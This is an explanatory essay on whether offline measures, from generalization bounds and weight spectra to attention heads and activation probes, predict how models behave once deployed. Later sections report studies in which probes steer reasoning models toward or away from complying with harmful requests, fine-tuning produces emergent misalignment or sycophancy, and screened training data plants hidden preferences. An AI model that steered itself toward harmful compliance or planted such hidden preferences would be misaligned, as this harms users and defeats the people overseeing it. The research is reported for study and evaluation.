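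A 2020 NeurIPS competition invited new measures for predicting generalization. The winning entry, Natekar and Sharma's *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), used networks' activations instead of relying on weights alone.

### Small changes to training

In *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) asked whether a measure stays the same when the network's performance does. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures from FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They repeated the runs with a different optimizer or learning rate.

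Under the optimizer SGD with momentum, at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Under Adam, another popular optimizer, it was around 0.1 and went up and down. When Adam's learning rate was reduced to 0.001, the path norm started above 100,000 again and fell about ten-thousandfold. The test error barely differed between the three versions.

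In another experiment, a growing share of the training labels was corrupted. This makes the networks worse, so a useful measure should rise with the share of corrupted labels. With SGD, the path norm rose at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell at 0.001. With Adam, a tenfold change in the learning rate also reversed the trend.

After the network had classified every training picture correctly, the path norm slowly fell under SGD but rose about a hundredfold under Adam. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam increases the scale of the network's outputs, which is consistent with the earlier warning about cross-entropy.

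Zhang and Louis accept that optimizers influence which function a network learns, and that a good measure should therefore respond to them. They object to measures that change by orders of magnitude while the test error stays almost the same.

They also show that rescaling is relevant to modern networks, many of which contain normalization layers that can cancel out the overall size of the weights. For a fully scale-invariant network, they prove that two different training schedules produce the same function at every step, although the weights grow much larger under one of them. In a test on MNIST, the error stayed near 10% as they increased this effect, while the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude.

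One study compared measures using pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. In a typical pair, the path norm differed by a factor of about 2.9, a standard PAC-Bayes measure by about 1.7, and the product of spectral norms by roughly 10²⁸. The number of weights never differed because each comparison used a single architecture, and Zhang and Louis point out that this stability doesn't make the number of weights a good predictor.

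The size of these factors depends on how the measure is scaled. Taking a measure's square root ranks networks the same way but turns a factor of 100 into a factor of 10. A threefold difference is also harmless if good and bad networks usually differ by a factor of a million. The reversed trends are stronger evidence, because no rescaling that preserves the ranking can remove them.

The PAC-Bayes measure failed in a different way. Zhang and Louis chose a version that researchers regard as one of the best and trained the same architecture on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which are progressively harder. The test errors differed clearly, but the measure was nearly identical for all three. Its formula contains the number of training examples, the size of the weights and the amount of noise they can tolerate. The difficulty of the data can affect the measure only through the last two, and evidently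 had little effect on it in this test.

### A bound that ignores the finished weights

Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. It starts from the probability P that a network with random weights would happen to label the whole training set correctly. For a two-class problem with n training examples, the error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1),

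where δ and γ are small allowances for bad luck.

Suppose n is 10,000 and both allowances are 0.01. If P is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on the error is about 10%. Harder data might reduce P to e⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which raises the bound to 26%. If the labels are coin flips and the architecture favours no labelling over any other, P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is 50%, which is the error rate of random guessing. On this account, networks generalize well when their architecture already favours functions that fit the data.

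The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and fell with the error as the training sets grew. It also rose with the error when Zhang and Louis scrambled the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, so it can learn equally well if every image is scrambled in the same way. In that case the error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When the training and test images were scrambled differently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

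But the bound doesn't use the trained weights. Two networks with the same architecture and training data get the same value, even if one learned much more than the other, so the bound can't help anyone choose between them. In the terms of ISO/IEC 9126, it assesses the architecture and training data rather than the product. It also applies to a random function that fits the training data, not necessarily to the deployed network. Computing P requires approximating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out feature learning, the process by which a network develops its own useful descriptions of the data. Zhang and Louis acknowledge these limits and present the bound as a reference point for testing other measures.

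### Takeuchi's criterion

Takeuchi's information criterion, a statistical formula from 1976, faces a similar restriction. It estimates the generalization gap from two properties of the training loss. For a model with one weight, the estimate is proportional to C/H, where C measures how much the gradient of the loss varies between training examples and H measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the weight's best value. If the gradients vary a lot and the curve is shallow, a different sample of data could have produced a very different weight. Multiplying the weight by ten divides both C and H by 100, so the ratio stays the same and passes the rescaling test. For a model with many weights, C and H are matrices, and the estimate uses the trace of H⁻¹C (the sum of its diagonal entries).

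*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested the criterion on more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures and four datasets. Exact calculation is impractical for most networks, since even the small ResNet-8 would need about 200 terabytes of memory, so the study used approximations for the larger ones. The estimates correlated well with the generalization gap in very wide networks that behave almost like linear models during training, a condition called the "neural tangent kernel regime". Outside that regime the correlation disappeared, and in one small network it was negative.

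Naganuma and colleagues left out batch normalization and data augmentation, two common training techniques, because both can move a network outside the conditions where the theory applies. They also used validation data to estimate the correction, and anyone who has validation data can measure the gap directly. The criterion may still save time during training. In one trial, using it early on led to the best of several candidate settings, while using the ordinary validation loss led to the third best.

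### The shape of the weight spectrum

The strongest evidence for judging a network's quality from its weights alone comes from published, pretrained models. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, studied such models with a method that needs neither data nor training records.

The weights of a layer form a matrix, W. The eigenvalues of WᵀW show how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. When the weights are random, the eigenvalues lie in a limited band. Training tends to produce a few much larger ones, and the method describes this tail with a power law. The density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−α), so if α is 3, doubling λ cuts the density to an eighth. According to the theory, most layers of a well-trained network have an α between 2 and 6. A higher α indicates that a layer has learned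 too little, and a lower α indicates that it has overfitted.

Measures based on these eigenvalues strongly predicted the quality of image models when Martin, Peng and Mahoney compared models within the same group. That summary comes from Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, whose team includes Mahoney. They derived a new measure that uses only the final layer. At its standard setting it is a constant plus half the logarithm of

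(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues) / (geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

For eigenvalues of 1, 4 and 16, the arithmetic mean is 7, the geometric mean is 4, and their ratio is 1.75. If all three eigenvalues were 4, the ratio would be 1, the lowest and best possible value. Doubling every weight doesn't change the ratio.

The measure requires no data, yet across a large collection of published image networks it had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy, much stronger than the correlations for the older spectral measures. It did not work for vision transformers, an important modern type of image network, or for networks that apply dropout just before the final layer.

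The evidence for language models is weaker. Wilson and colleagues report correlations of −0.66 for six models in the Pythia family and −0.77 for six in the Qwen3.5 family. Randomly ordering six models would give a correlation at least as negative about one time in 11 for the Pythia figure and one time in 20 for the Qwen3.5 figure. Larger models in a family also tend to score higher, and the correlations are not adjusted for size.

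They report much higher correlations, above 0.92, between their measure and the test error of individual networks during training. However, they set one parameter using the point in training at which test error was lowest, so the measure needed test results. Without this adjustment, it correlated poorly with test error for the image networks.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) reject the whole approach in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They first apply the rescaling argument, which defeats several of the older spectral measures but not α, because multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number doesn't change the shape of their tail. They then challenge α by replacing single layers of trained networks.

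In 100 networks trained on MNIST, resetting any one of the third, fourth or fifth layers to its values from before training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but often pushed that layer's α far outside the 2–6 range. Filling a layer with fresh random numbers instead reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, yet a fair number of these networks had a layer with an α of around 5. When layers were randomised in larger image and language models, the new α had almost no correlation with performance (coefficients from −0.13 to 0.01).

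These experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that α can identify faulty layers, because a randomised layer that breaks the network is clearly faulty. They don't refute a correlation among normal, finished models, since nobody deploys a network with a randomised layer.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small networks on MNIST while keeping α within 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the three ranges. MNIST is an easy task, and all of these networks did worse than normally trained ones. Still, the result supports their suggestion that healthy networks tend to have similar values of α partly because people initialise and train them in similar ways. If so, α could predict quality among conventional models but stop doing so when someone changes the initialisation or training method, just as code metrics often stopped being predictive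 when Nagappan and colleagues applied them to another project.

### More data of the same kind

Even a perfect measure of the generalization gap would have a narrow use, because the gap concerns only in-distribution data. For a network trained on FashionMNIST, that means small greyscale pictures of single garments on a plain background. The gap would not measure how well the network classifies the phone photographs a shop's customers would send, such as creased shirts on unmade beds.

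Suppose the network misclassifies 1% of its training pictures, 7% of new FashionMNIST pictures and 27% of customers' photographs. A perfect measure would predict the 6-point gap between the first two figures, which the developers could find with an ordinary test. It would not predict the further 20 points, which come from distribution shift. Wilson and colleagues' language-model comparisons go slightly beyond predicting the first gap, because their benchmarks are not simply more of the training text, but those benchmarks are also offline tests.

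## Attention patterns and activations as predictors of behaviour on new inputs

Two networks can have the same test score and still behave differently on inputs unlike those in the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do about equally well on new in-distribution data. Chance then largely determines which of these models the developers get.

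Researchers trained ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting weights. On new, ordinary photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the spread was about 20 times as large. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on corrupted ones.

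The lack of correlation is unsurprising, since the 50 networks barely differed on the ordinary test. A set of larger networks, trained on far more data, averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones. We can therefore use the ordinary test to identify the better kind of network, but not to choose among 50 networks of the same kind.

The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly differed on a fifth type. A clinic using the fifth type could get different risk estimates depending on which version it received.

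Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Using the ink improved its score on the ordinary test, so retraining it on the same data would probably reproduce the fault. When a training procedure is underspecified, some runs may produce a good model, but an inspector can't tell which ones from the ordinary test score. However, the 50 networks have different weights, and something in those weights must explain why they behave differently. An inspector might be able to find it before the networks are given unfamiliar inputs.

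### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 270 small networks. Each network read a string of brackets and accepted or rejected it. The training data fitted two rules. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from left to right.

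| String | Opening minus closing brackets, after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Type of string in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | No |

A network could classify every familiar string correctly by learning either rule, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings like "())(", for which the rules give different answers. Sixty-six networks accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 classified these strings by their first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have led to wrong answers.

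The networks were Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A Transformer passes information between positions in a text through attention heads. When a head processes one position, it gives a weight to each position it can draw on, then uses those weights to combine what the network has computed there. The weights add up to 1, so they show how the head's "attention" is divided. These networks produced their verdict at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the attention from that marker.

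Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention weights separated positions with a negative running count from the rest. In the familiar string "()))", the count is negative at the third and fourth brackets. A head that gives each of these a weight of 0.4, and the first two brackets 0.05 each, separates them clearly. The reverse pattern also counts. They classed a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. An inspector can make this check without showing the network a string like "())(".

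No single-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no hierarchical head.

Li and colleagues also tested the check on networks they had not used to fit their predictors. They scored it with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

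| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings here are the network's depth, its width and the strength of weight decay, a technique that shrinks weights during training. When the predictors had already encountered the settings, these were more useful than measures of the network's internals, just as the rule of thumb about dropout predicted better than sharpness in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. For combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not encountered, the settings were almost useless, but attention patterns still carried some information.

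### Predictors that oppose what they predict

A pattern that predicts a rule may not be part of how the network applies it. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means disabling part of a network and observing what changes. Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, so that no head could single out any position.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of hierarchical head. Some heads consistently gave more attention to positions with a negative count. Networks with these heads became worse at rejecting the unfamiliar strings after ablation, which is consistent with the heads helping to apply the nesting rule. Other heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, attended to negative positions only when the string also ended on a negative count, and otherwise attended to the rest. Networks with these heads became better at rejecting the strings after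 ablation. The sign-matching heads had therefore been suppressing the nesting rule, even though they were about as strongly associated with it as the other heads.

Li and colleagues find this suppression when they classify heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A forecaster would have only the heads' behaviour on familiar strings, and when the heads are classified by that, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring negative positions on unfamiliar ones. The heads that made the forecasts possible therefore seem mostly to have supported the rule.

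A second, simpler experiment tested whether attention heads that predict a model's behaviour also cause it. It used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a model can form the question by moving either one to the front. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does", so only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a grammatical question. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which method a model would use in unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of 0.76. But ablating these heads in the 59 models that had them changed average performance by less than one percentage point.

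Ablation results can depend on the inputs. In the bracket networks, spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings might conclude that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar data but become unreliable on other data. If so, the near-zero effect in the question-forming models is only weak evidence that their heads do nothing.

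The bracket networks have at most 153,000 weights, and their designers knew in advance which two rules to look for. So Li and colleagues present the difference between what predicts behaviour and what causes it as "a proof of existence" and do not claim that it holds generally.

### Features that cause an answer

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this conclusion. It reports that the most robust predictors of whether a language model will answer an individual question correctly are internal features that help to cause its answers.

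One of their tasks asks whether an item costs between two given amounts. A sensible way to solve it is to compare the price with each limit and combine the results. Huang and colleagues used earlier research on how models do this to locate activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that carry the intermediate results. Their main method then tests whether a new answer came about in the usual way. In a simplified form, it has these steps:

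1. Run the model on the new question and record the activations that carry the intermediate result.
2. Run the model on an old question that it answers correctly, but replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the output changes to the answer the model gave to the new question.
4. Repeat this with other old questions and calculate how often the answers match.

If the model reached its new answer through the usual mechanism, transplanting the activations should also transfer the answer. If something else about the question produced the answer, the transplant often won't transfer it, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

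Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with an ordinary probe trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They first used prices in dollars, then changed the currency sign to lira. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The table gives the AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Predictor | Dollars | Lira |
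|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Ordinary probe, last word of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Transplanted activations | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The ordinary probe was the best of the three on familiar questions, but changing one symbol removed most of its advantage over guessing. The transplant method lost much less, and it gave the best predictions for eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

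These results depend partly on how the method scores a match. The figures above come from a version that extracts the answer from the model's output. A simpler version, which uses the probabilities of the first few words or word fragments, scored only 0.624 on the lira questions. The method also needs a reasonable outline of how the model solves the task, and nobody has one for most of what people ask language models to do. Huang and colleagues say that causal methods did not outperform the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to algebra, where the outline was very incomplete.

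### What the two studies disagree about

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that a feature the model doesn't use can still help predict its behaviour. Their question-forming models are a counterexample to Huang and colleagues' claim, unless backup mechanisms compensated for the ablation.

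The two studies disagree largely because they predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers would be wrong. There is little reason to expect a feature that plays no part in producing those answers to keep tracking them when the questions change. Li and colleagues compared many models and predicted which rule each had learned. A feature can identify the rule without helping to produce the model's answers, as long as the training runs that produce the rule also tend to produce the feature.

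Neither study supports assuming that a feature predicts a model's behaviour just because it affects that behaviour. Huang and colleagues found that some features in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. In the price task, for example, a model has to read the price before comparing it with anything else. Altering the activations that represent the price would change the answer, but a correct representation of the price would not show that the model had made the comparison correctly.

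Whether a feature must help cause a behaviour to predict it matters most when developers change how they train their models. A trace that depends on shared training history may disappear under a new training method, and the same concern applied to α, the measure of the weight spectrum. In the bracket networks, the hierarchical-head check was less accurate under new training settings. A feature that helps cause a particular model's behaviour avoids this problem, although the ablation results show that its role can still change with the inputs.

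*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that explanations can be underspecified too. It imagines a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors, and no men who aren't doctors. An inspector finds a neuron that causes the model to choose masculine words. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which would not. Both explanations fit the familiar data equally well. Lee and colleagues therefore want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone uses them to evaluate the model. The test here would be to give the model sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't.

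### Forecasting the end of a response

A large language model may reason at length before it answers, and its activations during that reasoning might indicate what it will do. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models and six behaviours, including complying with a harmful request and siding with a user who is in the wrong.

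To estimate how likely each behaviour was at each point in a response, the researchers stopped the model after every sentence, had it finish the response ten times from there, and counted how often the behaviour occurred. Small differences in wording could change these rates a lot. In one example, the model complied 70% of the time when its response began "Okay, so I need to", but 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to".

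Kortukov and colleagues then trained probes to estimate these probabilities directly from the activations at the end of each sentence. The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how common each behaviour was. In a later test of gpt-oss-20b without any steering, only 7.7% of responses showed the "wealth-seeking" behaviour, so always predicting its absence would be right most of the time. The average error is more informative. It was typically 10 to 20 percentage points for free-form responses and 20 to 30 points for multiple-choice questions, and was always clearly lower than the error from predicting the average every time.

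The forecasts could also be used to change a model's behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues had a model write several candidates for each next sentence and kept the one with the highest or lowest forecast from a slightly more complex probe. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised the rate of compliance in the refusal test from its usual 70% to 90%, or lowered it to 29%.

Probes trained only on final answers were much worse at forecasting. They could detect a behaviour already present in the text, but they did poorly early in the reasoning, when the outcome was still open. This is a reason for caution, because researchers often build probes from finished responses and then treat them as measures of what a model is inclined to do.

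The training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the study shows that activations can predict what happens later in a conversation when the questions are like those used in training. It does not test whether the same probes would work on the questions a company's customers ask.

### Forecasting the effects of training

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can have unintended side effects. For instance, models fine-tuned on insecure computer code may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Developers would benefit from forecasting such effects before they pay for the training.

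Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, attempted this with the activations of the model before fine-tuning. They ran the model on the training examples, recorded its activations at the end of each one and averaged them. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If h is the average and a is the normal activation, the altered activation is

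ã = a + αh,

where α sets the strength of the change (it has nothing to do with the α of the weight spectrum). The altered model's answers serve as the forecast.

In one experiment, the training data carried a hidden preference for something, such as pandas, although people and language models had screened the data and found no reference to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader.

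| Item | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were fairly close. For Reagan, the method predicted a modest rise, but the true figure rose to nearly 100%. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference almost vanished. The method still put the four changes in the right order, with Reagan highest and New York lowest. However, some of the forecast changes differ by only 0.2 or 0.4 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the method can even rank changes well.

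New York is a less clear failure than it looks. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, without the hidden preference, reduced how often the model chose New York to 0.8%, and the biased data made that choice slightly more likely than the ordinary data did. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) deals with this difficulty by asking forecasters to predict whether a dataset will increase a failure by more than harmless fine-tuning would.

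The choice of α is a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as the forecast. If "best" means closest to the fine-tuned model, nobody could make that choice before training. The forecast also depends on α. With four examples from the Reagan data, an α of 1 gave a forecast of 15.6%, while an α of 3 turned the output into nonsense and gave 0%.

In the cases Wang and colleagues timed, the method took between about a tenth and a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. That saving could make even a rough warning worthwhile, but the forecasts are too inaccurate to replace testing the fine-tuned model.

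*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses activations to predict which questions will draw misaligned answers from a fine-tuned model. It measures how far each test question is from the centre of the training data in the original model's activation space. Researchers can compute this distance before fine-tuning, and it strongly predicted how misaligned the tuned model's answer would be.

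### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Kortukov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and colleagues that used such directions to control a chatbot's character. Researchers usually find the direction by averaging the activations for responses that show the trait and subtracting the average for responses that don't. For flattery, if these averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the persona vector would be (2, 0), and a new response whose activations lie further along the first axis would count as more flattering. Adding the vector to the model's activations should make it flatter people more.

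Some evidence suggests that these directions persist through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at different stages of a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Vectors from early in that training could still steer the finished chatbot built from the same model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, leaves open whether its map of traits would transfer to other models or survive fine-tuning.

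Steering shows that changing a model's activations can change its behaviour, but not that activations along the vector in an unaltered model predict what it will do later. The vectors also come from finished responses, and Kortukov and colleagues found that probes trained on finished answers made poor forecasts.

Anyone who wants to forecast a trait also has a simpler option, which is to measure it in one kind of conversation and extrapolate. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one field and measured how often they gave bad advice in others. If p is the rate in the training field and q the rate in another field, they found that approximately

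Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should then give unsafe home-repair advice about 31% of the time. At 84% for medicine, the forecast for home repair is about 54%.

For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its results from the other four, the predictions typically explained 67% of the variance for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, without using any activations.

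But the line for unsafe advice depended on which layers the fine-tuning changed. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers, unsafe behaviour spread less to other fields, so the usual line would overestimate how much unsafe advice such a model gives. When they steered one of the models at different depths, the slope did not fall in the later layers as it had with fine-tuning.

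*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) also found behavioural tests hard to outperform. The study examined how training a model to show one of 24 traits affects the others. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best predictor of such side effects was the effect of the same training on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the same model to show the trait, without training it, gave 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to the results, reached only about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues still conclude that "generalization remains hard to predict".

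These baselines are hard for an activation-based method to beat. Wang and colleagues compared their method with keyword searches, a language model's reading of the data and random changes to the activations, none of which detected the hidden preferences. They did not compare it with results from fine-tuning another model.

### Hallucination detectors that learned the task

The clearest failure of transfer is in detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. Several research groups have built detectors that look for signs of hallucination in a model's activations or attention. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested these detectors on data from a different source and found that they failed to generalize.

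RAGTruth is a standard dataset in which models answer questions, summarise documents and turn structured data into prose. With Llama-2 7B, ReDeEP, a leading hallucination detector, had an AUC of 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.40 on the data-to-prose task, which is worse than guessing (0.50).

The overall score was higher because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-prose responses, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a classifier that used only the task type, calling every data-to-prose response a hallucination and every other response sound. Its AUC was 0.71, almost the same as ReDeEP's. They also showed that a simple probe could identify the data-to-prose task perfectly from the activations, probably because its prompts contain a distinctive data format. Task type is a confounder here,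 as class size was in El Emam and colleagues' study of code metrics.

Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors fitted to RAGTruth and applied them to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages.

| Detector | AUC on RAGTruth | AUC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier probe | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |
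| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 |

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The detectors differed in complexity, but they all performed close to chance outside their training data.

Activations may still contain a general sign of hallucination that these detectors missed. Hallucination covers several failures, such as misreading a document and inventing a fact, and there may be no single sign for all of them. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend looking for narrower signs, such as whether the model recognises the name of a person it is writing about. They also advise testing every detector on a dataset other than the one used to tune it. ReDeEP needs that check too, because its settings have to suit the dataset even though it is not trained like an ordinary probe.

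### Activations in deployed products

Some companies already run probes in products, mainly because reading activations the model has already computed takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for detecting attempts to misuse Google's models for cyberattacks. It reports that the probes worked well alongside other classifiers, but that distribution shift "remains a difficult problem" for both probes and classifiers based on language models.

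When a company runs a probe, the servers may also process requests in larger batches or store numbers less precisely than the researchers' computers did. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes to test whether these differences matter. A probe trained on prompts under one configuration still worked under another if the input was the same.

New kinds of input are harder to prepare for. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) considers developers who have to train a probe on artificial examples because they know little or nothing about their future users. Some concepts, such as whether an assistant had followed its instructions, required many kinds of example. For recognising high-stakes situations, one kind covered most of the others. The study simulated the developers' situation and did not use traffic from a live product.

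No published study appears to have used a model's activations or attention, measured before release, to predict its behaviour with real customers and then checked the prediction. Companies may have done this privately. The Gemini probes don't make such predictions, because they classify what users send to the model. Even a perfect probe of that kind would show only that someone had asked for help with a cyberattack, and the developers would still have to read the reply to find out whether the model had helped.

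## Self-driving cars: error on recorded data and driving in traffic

A deployed model's actions can change its later inputs, which is called feedback. If a self-driving car steers slightly too far left, its view of the road changes, and it must base its next decision on that new view. An image classifier has no such feedback, because its answer doesn't affect the next photograph it receives. A recording of a human driver cannot show what the model would have seen, because the human never drove where the model would have gone. Language-model agents that use tools raise the same problem, so testers who replay old conversations may have to simulate the tools' responses.

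In open-loop testing, a form of offline evaluation, testers run the model on recorded inputs and compare its output with what the human driver did. The model's output doesn't affect the next input, which comes from the recording. In closed-loop testing, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect the next input.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the model points it one degree off course. The error stays at one degree in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test a car that never corrected it would drift 1.7 metres sideways in ten seconds, enough to cross a lane marking.

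### How mistakes compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a model trained to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as a limit on how much more a drive can cost than the expert's. Suppose a drive has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the model disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps in recorded drives. The argument runs as follows:

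1. Until its first mistake, the model meets the same situations as the expert, so the error rate from the recordings applies.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at a particular step is therefore no higher than the recorded error rate at that step.
3. After that mistake, the car may be in a situation unlike anything in the training data. In the worst case, it does badly at every remaining step, which adds a cost of at most T.
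4. The error rates at all the steps add up to Tε. Multiplying this by the worst-case cost of T gives a limit of T²ε.

A network with an error rate of 1% is expected to make one mistake in 100 steps of recorded data, but the upper limit on its extra cost over a 100-step drive is 100² × 0.01 = 100. Doubling the number of steps doubles the expected mistakes to two and quadruples the limit to 400.

Here the limit is 100 bad steps out of 100, so it rules nothing out. A model could reach it by always making a mistake at the first step and never recovering, even if it matched the expert at the other 99 recorded steps. If the 1% risk were instead the same at every step, and the car still never recovered, about 37 steps would go badly on average. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which the same figures lead to about 29 mistakes.

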